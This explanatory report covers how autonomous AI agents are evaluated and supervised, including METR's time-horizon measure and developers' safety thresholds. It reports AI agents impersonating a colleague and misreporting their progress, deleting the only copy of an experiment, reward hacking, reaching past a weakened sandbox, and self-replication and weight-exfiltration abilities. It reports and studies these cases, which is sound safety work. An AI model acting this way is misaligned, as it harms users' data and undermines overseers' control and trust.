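# Evaluating the autonomy of frontier AI agents, and whether long-running agents need mandatory human supervision

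## What it means for an agent to act without supervision

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and a goal and takes a series of actions by itself. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent that uses the same model can search the web, run code, edit files or send messages, and picks each step after seeing the result of the last. Companies began releasing agents in large numbers in 2025, and some now work for hours or days between human instructions. Governments, developers and researchers disagree on whether a person should have to check such work along the way, partly because "autonomy" and "supervision" can each mean several things.

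### How an agent works

There is no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI's emphasizes the outcome (systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user), while Anthropic's emphasizes control (the model directs its own process and use of tools). Anthropic needed something it could count for its research, so its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents.

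An agent consists of a model and the ordinary software around it. The model, usually a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more of it), does the reasoning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding software the harness and lists its jobs: assembling the text the model reads, calling tools, tracking the state of the work, and scheduling checks and recovery.

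The model and the harness work in a loop. The model writes a thought about what to do and then an action, such as a command to open a file. The harness carries out the command and returns the result as an observation, which the model reads before it writes the next thought. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided 2,518 recorded runs into steps of this kind. Runs averaged 28 steps when the agent was repairing software and 33 when it was operating a computer through a text terminal, and the longest reached 200.

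An agent's loop can run without a person unless somebody builds a pause for approval into the harness, the software around the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of this software, therefore treats the level of autonomy as a setting that an operator can change for each task and each tool.

### What changes when runs get long

With a chatbot, a person reads each answer before it has any effect. In a discussion covered by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, contrasted chatbots with agents, which can "work on a problem for you for hours, days". One human instruction may set off two hundred actions. Anthropic observes that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global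 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further and calls it impossible for people to approve each action in long, complex chains.

Errors also carry forward into later steps. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never restored the account name. The run failed because of how these steps connected and because it never stopped for a check, though no single step was a familiar kind of model error.

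Even a small error rate can make an agent likely to fail a long task. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, each step is independent of the others, and any error ruins the task. It then completes a 10-step task with probability 0.99^10, about 90%, and a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, about 37%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats this calculation as a useful baseline but not an empirical law, because real runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly. Rahman and colleagues found that errors were far from independent. In software tasks, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

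These failures are hard for a supervisor to notice. Among runs with an identifiable first mistake, 69.5% never solved the task, and in 38.5% the agent's written reasoning never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that the fault typically began 18% of the way through, with the visible symptom appearing after roughly another two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs in that study. Because every run was a failure, the figures describe how failures unfold but not how common they are.

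This is a reason to check runs early as well as at the end, though an early check does not solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs; the failure built up gradually. A good final result can also hide damage. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find, and finished its task. The benchmark counted the run as solved, although the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

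How much a person could add also depends on the setting. Software agents that made a first mistake still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents, which get less feedback from their environment, did so 19% of the time, even though they usually noticed that something was wrong. Human attention therefore probably helps most where nothing else checks the work.

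### Three things people call autonomy

Most tests of autonomy measure the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish. The best-known result, the time horizon published by the independent evaluator METR, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take human experts.

A second sense is the time an agent actually runs without a person. The two senses are easy to confuse because both are measured in hours. Anthropic warns against comparing them directly, because a task that would take a person five hours need not take a model five hours. A long run also doesn't always reflect skill. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

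The third sense is authority, meaning what the agent may access and what it may do without asking. The Singapore Consensus covers this under least privilege, an old computer security principle that a program should get only the access its current task needs. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, divide authority further, into an agent's powers and how closely it is supervised. An agent that runs all day in the background may be able to use only a calculator, while an agent with many tools may keep asking its user for advice.

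A company or a regulator can set rules for how long an agent may run and what it may do. However, someone has to test the agent to find out how difficult a task it can manage.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user. They describe five levels, based on the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools and request the same across the levels. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

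| Level and user's role | What happens in the example | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms, summaries and code on request | Full control of the workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
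| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, asking which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, a paid tool or a sign-off on the report's format | Approves or refuses, and can name in advance the actions that need approval |
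| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with its own analysis and charts | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch |

Lassiter and Bent compare the user-role scale with three others. One measures the share of tasks a system performs alone, another describes the role of the AI instead of the user, and the third, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, has four grades based on whether an action needs human approval. The user-role scale is the most helpful for questions of supervision because each level comes with a list of what a person can still do.

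The framework has weak points, some of which its designers raise themselves. An approver may start approving requests without reviewing them, and an agent that should ask before consequential actions must first recognise which actions are consequential. At the observer level, small errors can compound with nobody to correct them. Feng and colleagues still see uses for that level where the agent works in a sealed environment, or where the material is so complex that a person would introduce mistakes. The definitions also pose a problem for lawmakers because a "user" can be another AI agent, so a system might consult its user at every turn without involving a human.

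### Four forms of supervision

The roles describe a working relationship. Supervision can also be classified by when the person acts, and this classification is more practical for a legal duty.

When every action needs approval, the agent proposes each step and waits. Many coding agents also offer auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking each time. With human checkpoints, the agent must stop only at chosen steps, until a person approves, changes or refuses the next one. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how the system pauses the action for such a review, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes accordingly. A designer can set the checkpoints in advance or have them triggered by warning signs such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low model confidence.

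Monitoring means a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it, but does not approve each step. Review means reading the logs or results after the agent has acted.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these forms by whether the process can produce a result without a person. Under required approval it cannot, so the agent waits if the supervisor is away. Under monitoring, the process runs by default and the supervisor can only divert it, so the agent continues in their absence. Periodic review comes too late to change the decision under review and can affect only later ones, unless the system holds back its output until someone has looked at it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks for approval only after doing something irreversible has notified the person without giving them any control.

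One system can combine the forms. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can still set limits on the braking in advance, such as how sensitive the trigger should be. Such limits, like the permissions an agent receives before it starts, complement the four forms but do not involve a person during the run.

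An approval gate takes time, and *Agent-Native Applications* cautions that review quality can fall when requests come too often or under time pressure. Monitoring takes attention and depends on somebody noticing a problem. In practice the supervisor is often the user, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, so the person who wants the job finished is also responsible for stopping it.

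### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

How much supervision an agent needs depends on its capabilities and its propensities, which tests measure separately. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines both terms. An agent has a capability if it would usually succeed at something when it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. Its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. The relevant propensity for supervision is how often the agent does something harmful when it has the chance and nobody told it to. Neither property implies the other. For example, a model may know how to help someone build a weapon but reliably decline to do so.

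Evaluation has mostly focused on capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a proper formal model for propensities, which capability testing has long had. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour under pressure.

Suppose agent A attempts a harmful act in 1 of every 10,000 runs and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, while agent B attempts the same act in 1 of every 100 runs and succeeds in 20%. The expected number of harms is the number of runs multiplied by the attempt rate, the success rate, and the share of harms that get past any checkpoint.

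| Over one million runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harms with no checkpoint | 90 | 2,000 |
| Harms with a checkpoint that stops 80% | 18 | 400 |

Agent A is much more capable of causing harm than Agent B, but it is also safer. Without a checkpoint, A causes fewer harms than B does with one. A checkpoint would have to stop 95.5% of B's harms to bring them down to A's unsupervised level.

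The example assumes that every harm is equally bad, but a more capable agent might do more damage each time it succeeds. The order reverses if one of A's harms is more than about 22 times as serious as one of B's. Capability therefore still matters, particularly for the worst outcomes.

Low propensities are also hard to measure. In a test of 1,000 runs, B would make about ten attempts, while A would have roughly a 90% chance of making none, so a tester could easily conclude that A would never make one. Asking the model what it would do is a poor substitute for testing because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue, a model's answers about a hypothetical scenario are unlikely to represent how an agent built on that model behaves with real tools and a stream of real information.

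A capability score alone is therefore not enough to determine how much supervision an agent needs. Governments and developers have to decide whether supervision should be compulsory, for which agents, and in what form.

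## METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of agent capability

The time horizon is the most widely followed attempt to measure how difficult a task an agent can manage. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, introduced it in March 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, most of METR's money comes from private philanthropies, and the major AI companies give it computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help with testing their models. Investors now follow its chart of time horizons as closely as AI researchers do.

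METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

### How METR runs the test

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success, so a program can score the result. A typical long task is to debug a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

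METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours instead of two and a half. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human time and uses an estimate.

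METR then connects the model to a harness. It adjusts the setup on a few practice tasks so that faulty software doesn't lower the score and the time horizon measures the model's capability.

The agent makes six independent attempts at each task in a separate, larger group, with limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Each attempt either passes or fails. (In a technical note from March 2026, METR gives eight attempts as typical.)

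Agents sometimes pass a task in a way its author did not intend, which is called reward hacking, and these passes are not genuine. METR looks for them with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review the suspicious runs and settle the scores. All the runs for one model would in theory take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks and some tasks need repair.

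### The formula and a worked example

Agents usually complete short tasks and fail long ones. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0% as tasks get longer. In the model that METR sets out in its technical note, the probability p that an agent completes a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each agent's results, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

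horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. At a success rate p of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so 2 = 16 × (1/4)^(1/β). Then (1/4)^(1/β) is 1/8, so 1/β is 1.5. The horizon at higher success rates can be calculated from the same values, h = 16 hours and 1/β = 1.5.

| Required success rate | 1/p − 1 | Horizon of the invented agent |
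|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.25 | 2 hours |
| 95% | 0.0526 | about 12 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0101 | about 1 minute |

The eightfold drop between the first two rows is realistic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR originally estimated that model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, nearly an elevenfold drop. METR later found that a curve-fitting mistake had made 80% horizons look too short, so the true gap was probably somewhat smaller.

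### What the example implies for leaving an agent alone

If a company wants to give the hypothetical agent work that nobody will check, and can accept one failure in a hundred, it should assign tasks that take an expert about a minute, according to the formula. If it instead used the headline figure and assigned 16-hour tasks, half of them would fail.

The one-minute figure is only an illustration, because METR does not think its suite can measure such high reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and time. Broken tasks would also matter far more, since a faulty scorer on one task in a hundred would make a perfect agent appear to fail 1% of the time.

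The logistic curve is also least reliable for easy tasks. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Several other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons for the same model that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2.

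METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the ones it can measure. In January 2026, it calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. If the 99% horizon of the invented agent's successors doubled at that rate, it would pass one hour in a little over two years. The case for checking every short task may therefore weaken quickly, even though the 99% horizon is now far below the headline figure.

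An agent with a 50% success rate may complete some tasks every time and fail others every time. METR looked at how an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always completed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could leave the agent alone with the tasks it reliably completes, but would have to test it on the company's own tasks to identify them. Trying again would not help with the tasks the agent always fails.

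How much harm a failure causes also matters. If an automatic test rejects an agent's code, the company can discard it and try again, so even an agent that fails half the time may be useful without supervision. A mistaken payment, however, may be impossible to reverse. METR's pass-or-fail score does not reflect how harmful a failure is, so an agent that gives up and an agent that destroys the data it was working on would both get zero.

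### A measure of difficulty, not of time without supervision

The hours in a 16-hour time horizon refer to how long a task takes a human expert. METR explicitly rejects the common assumption that an agent with this horizon can work for 16 hours by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up, so an agent might finish a 16-hour task well before the end of a working day. An agent that runs all week on a long list of five-minute jobs might still have a short horizon.

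The human experts are also newcomers to each task. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as something a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A person who already knew the project would often need less time, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean an agent can replace two days of an experienced employee's work.

METR's tests omit most of the information needed to decide how closely to supervise an agent. Nobody approves the agent's steps or corrects it during a run, so the results cannot show whether a human checkpoint would have prevented a failure. The agent also works in a test environment, where its mistakes have no real consequences.

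The tests also do not measure propensity. METR gives the agent a task and counts only how often it succeeds. The search for gamed scores comes closest to measuring propensity, since it finds agents taking routes that the task's author did not intend. But for the time horizon, METR uses the search to correct scores, not to estimate how often agents behave this way. Two agents with the same horizon could differ in their attempt rates as much as agents A and B in the earlier example.

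### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this growth through individual models. The model behind the original ChatGPT could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025.

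As models improved, METR began to run out of tasks they could not do. In January 2026 it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to game or the scoring program contained errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others.

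The new suite changed the time horizons measured for the same models. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, progress looked faster, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A time horizon therefore depends on the tasks used to measure it, and figures from different suites are not strictly comparable.

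The larger suite soon became too easy as well. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and this model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence about its upper limit. In March, METR also removed an extra term that had mistakenly made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's technical note.

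On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Progress had been faster than expected, even inside METR. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, notes that the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. METR's measurements came close to that level more than seven months early.

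METR published a larger update on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to the paper's full title, these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review.

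Newsroom America reports that METR found some abilities are still improving exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, whereas the original paper gave seven. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. The seven-month figure includes the slower years from 2019, while METR calculated in January that the doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

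The update also covers work that programs can't easily score, which METR had started to include in its tests earlier in the year. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, one of the five tasks was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. In the November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then judged.

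Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations from that last test useful. The same article says METR judged newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being good enough for METR to use. In that case, models are still weak at this kind of judgment but have improved noticeably within a year. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

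METR chose these tasks because AI research involves designing experiments and judging arguments, and it wants to know how much AI is speeding up that research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the same question. The tasks are just as relevant to supervision, because a person may be the only safeguard when no program can check a result, and METR has the least evidence about how reliable agents are at that kind of work.

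### Criticism of the method

Critics most often object that the tasks are too clean. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them contrived and argues that the results are almost no help in judging whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None requires dealing with other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and few punish a mistake. Lee adds that, in a workplace, the goal may change partway through and people may disagree about whether the job was done well.

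METR accepts most of this. In its original paper, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it later found that their scores dropped substantially when it judged their output as a whole instead of using an automatic test. METR defends a narrower claim about growth. It found similar exponential growth in other subjects, although the horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The growth may therefore be general even though a figure of 16 hours applies only to tasks like those in the suite.

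Results from ordinary work support the critics' view that METR's figure overstates how capable agents are. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do on research inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents doing such research succeed on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. An employer that used METR's figure to decide how much work to leave unchecked would probably leave too much.

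The human completion times are another weak point. Witkin describes METR's human sample as very small and biased towards its staff's peers. METR reports that the participants are professionals in the relevant fields, which partly answers him, but most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they do not represent programmers in general.

In its technical note, METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its length estimates fall within a factor of 4. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its estimate is too high. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, although METR thinks the reduction could be anywhere from zero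 to 60%. As a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

METR's method can also make horizons too low, because it averages only the successful human attempts. A task that defeats most people can look short if the few who finish it are fast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

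The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This would be expected if the errors were similar across tasks. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with difficulty would be more serious because it would distort the trend. This could happen if METR's strongest participants had attempted the hardest tasks, making those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

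The confidence intervals remain wide even without these errors. The January suite gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper limit was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times before the new suite. The intervals are still wide mainly because the suite has few tasks. About 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so a few of them can change the result considerably.

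Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded publicly available tasks, and almost all of the difference came from a group of five machine learning problems. Training on those problems could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the model also does well on similar problems elsewhere. METR suspects instead that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. It does not dispute the criticism of its intervals, and Lee reports that its staff have urged people not to treat the latest figures as precise.

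None of these errors is large enough to explain the growth in time horizon from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a 180-fold increase in three years. But they could change whether a model needs supervision under a rule that makes it compulsory above a fixed horizon. With a limit of 10 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would need supervision if METR counted all its tasks, but would be exempt if METR counted only the private ones.

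## The autonomy tests developers run before release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each have a voluntary safety policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. None of the three companies uses a fixed time horizon as a threshold. Before releasing a model, each company tests it against its thresholds and usually publishes the results in a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks.

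Developers used to treat autonomy as a separate category. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, listed it beside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Developers now mostly test particular things an agent might do on its own, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack, copying itself to other computers or doing AI research. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

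| Threshold | What it takes to meet it | Latest finding | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | A model can attack well-defended systems without human direction | GPT-6 Astra met it in September 2026 | Stricter isolation, encryption, monitoring of tool use |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A model has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that serious sabotage is plausible | Risk rated low for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Regular reports on abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
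| Anthropic: automated research | Models could replace the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed | Met in November 2026, on expected progress | Security research, logging of AI development, outside review |

### Cyberattacks from start to finish

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

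In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out this level of ability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. OpenAI (2026) described Astra as its first model to reach Critical in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which it released the next month. The company added stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of its tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It still released the model, so a Critical rating triggers safeguards but doesn't bar release.

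The words "without human intervention" describe Astra's capability, not its propensity to attack things unasked.

Anthropic also tests cyber abilities, although its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no separate threshold for them. One benchmark contains 1,829 already published vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and a model may have read about published flaws in training. A security firm's test is a better sign of real ability. According to Anthropic, the firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

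Anthropic's main response is to restrict who can use these abilities. It sells the same model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but its filters block high-risk cyber tasks and pass those requests to an older model. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. These measures control who can instruct the agent, but they don't ensure that anyone supervises it while it works.

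### Surviving and copying itself

An agent that could copy itself to new computers and pay for them might keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench to measure how close models were to being able to copy themselves in this way. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover four abilities: getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of storage, getting the copy to run elsewhere, and keeping it running for a long time.

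The institute tested five models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. With ten attempts at each task, it scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest versions. The institute concluded that models could manage many of the steps in self-replication but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. Success at individual steps is weak evidence that an agent could replicate itself, since it would need to complete all of them in sequence. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success at each of the four abilities would complete the sequence about 6% of the time.

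Developers have since made self-replication part of a broader concern about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's 2025 framework revision classed autonomous replication as a research topic, outside the categories that trigger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) no longer lists autonomy among its four main risks, but includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The April 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misalignment and machine learning research in one chapter, and the company tracks models' stealth and situational awareness (their knowledge of their own circumstances).

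Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. This change of focus is sensible because an agent that already works on its developer's computers could do serious damage without stealing its own weights or finding money to run them.

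The newer assessments, however, are harder to compare across models. RepliBench produced scores, whereas Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds an argument from eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic still measures some related behaviour. Help Net Security reports that, in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, down from 39% for Mythos 5, though it also suspected more often that it was being tested.

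### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, each new model arrives sooner, and its developer has less time to check that it is safe before using it to build the next one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI).

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

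- Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even faster progress.

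Some readers were unsure what Anthropic meant by doubling, so in April 2026 the company clarified that it means making as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. Because improvements multiply, this produces far more than twice the normal yearly gain. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and fitting two such years into one gives a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. In general, a normal yearly gain of G becomes G^r when progress is r times as fast.

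Doubling researchers' productivity would not double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If both that estimate and METR's estimate of overall progress are right, productivity rose twelvefold while the pace of progress only doubled.

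### How Anthropic came to meet the threshold

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was a speed-up factor just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

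In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

METR published its own assessment the same day. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

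The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
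| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

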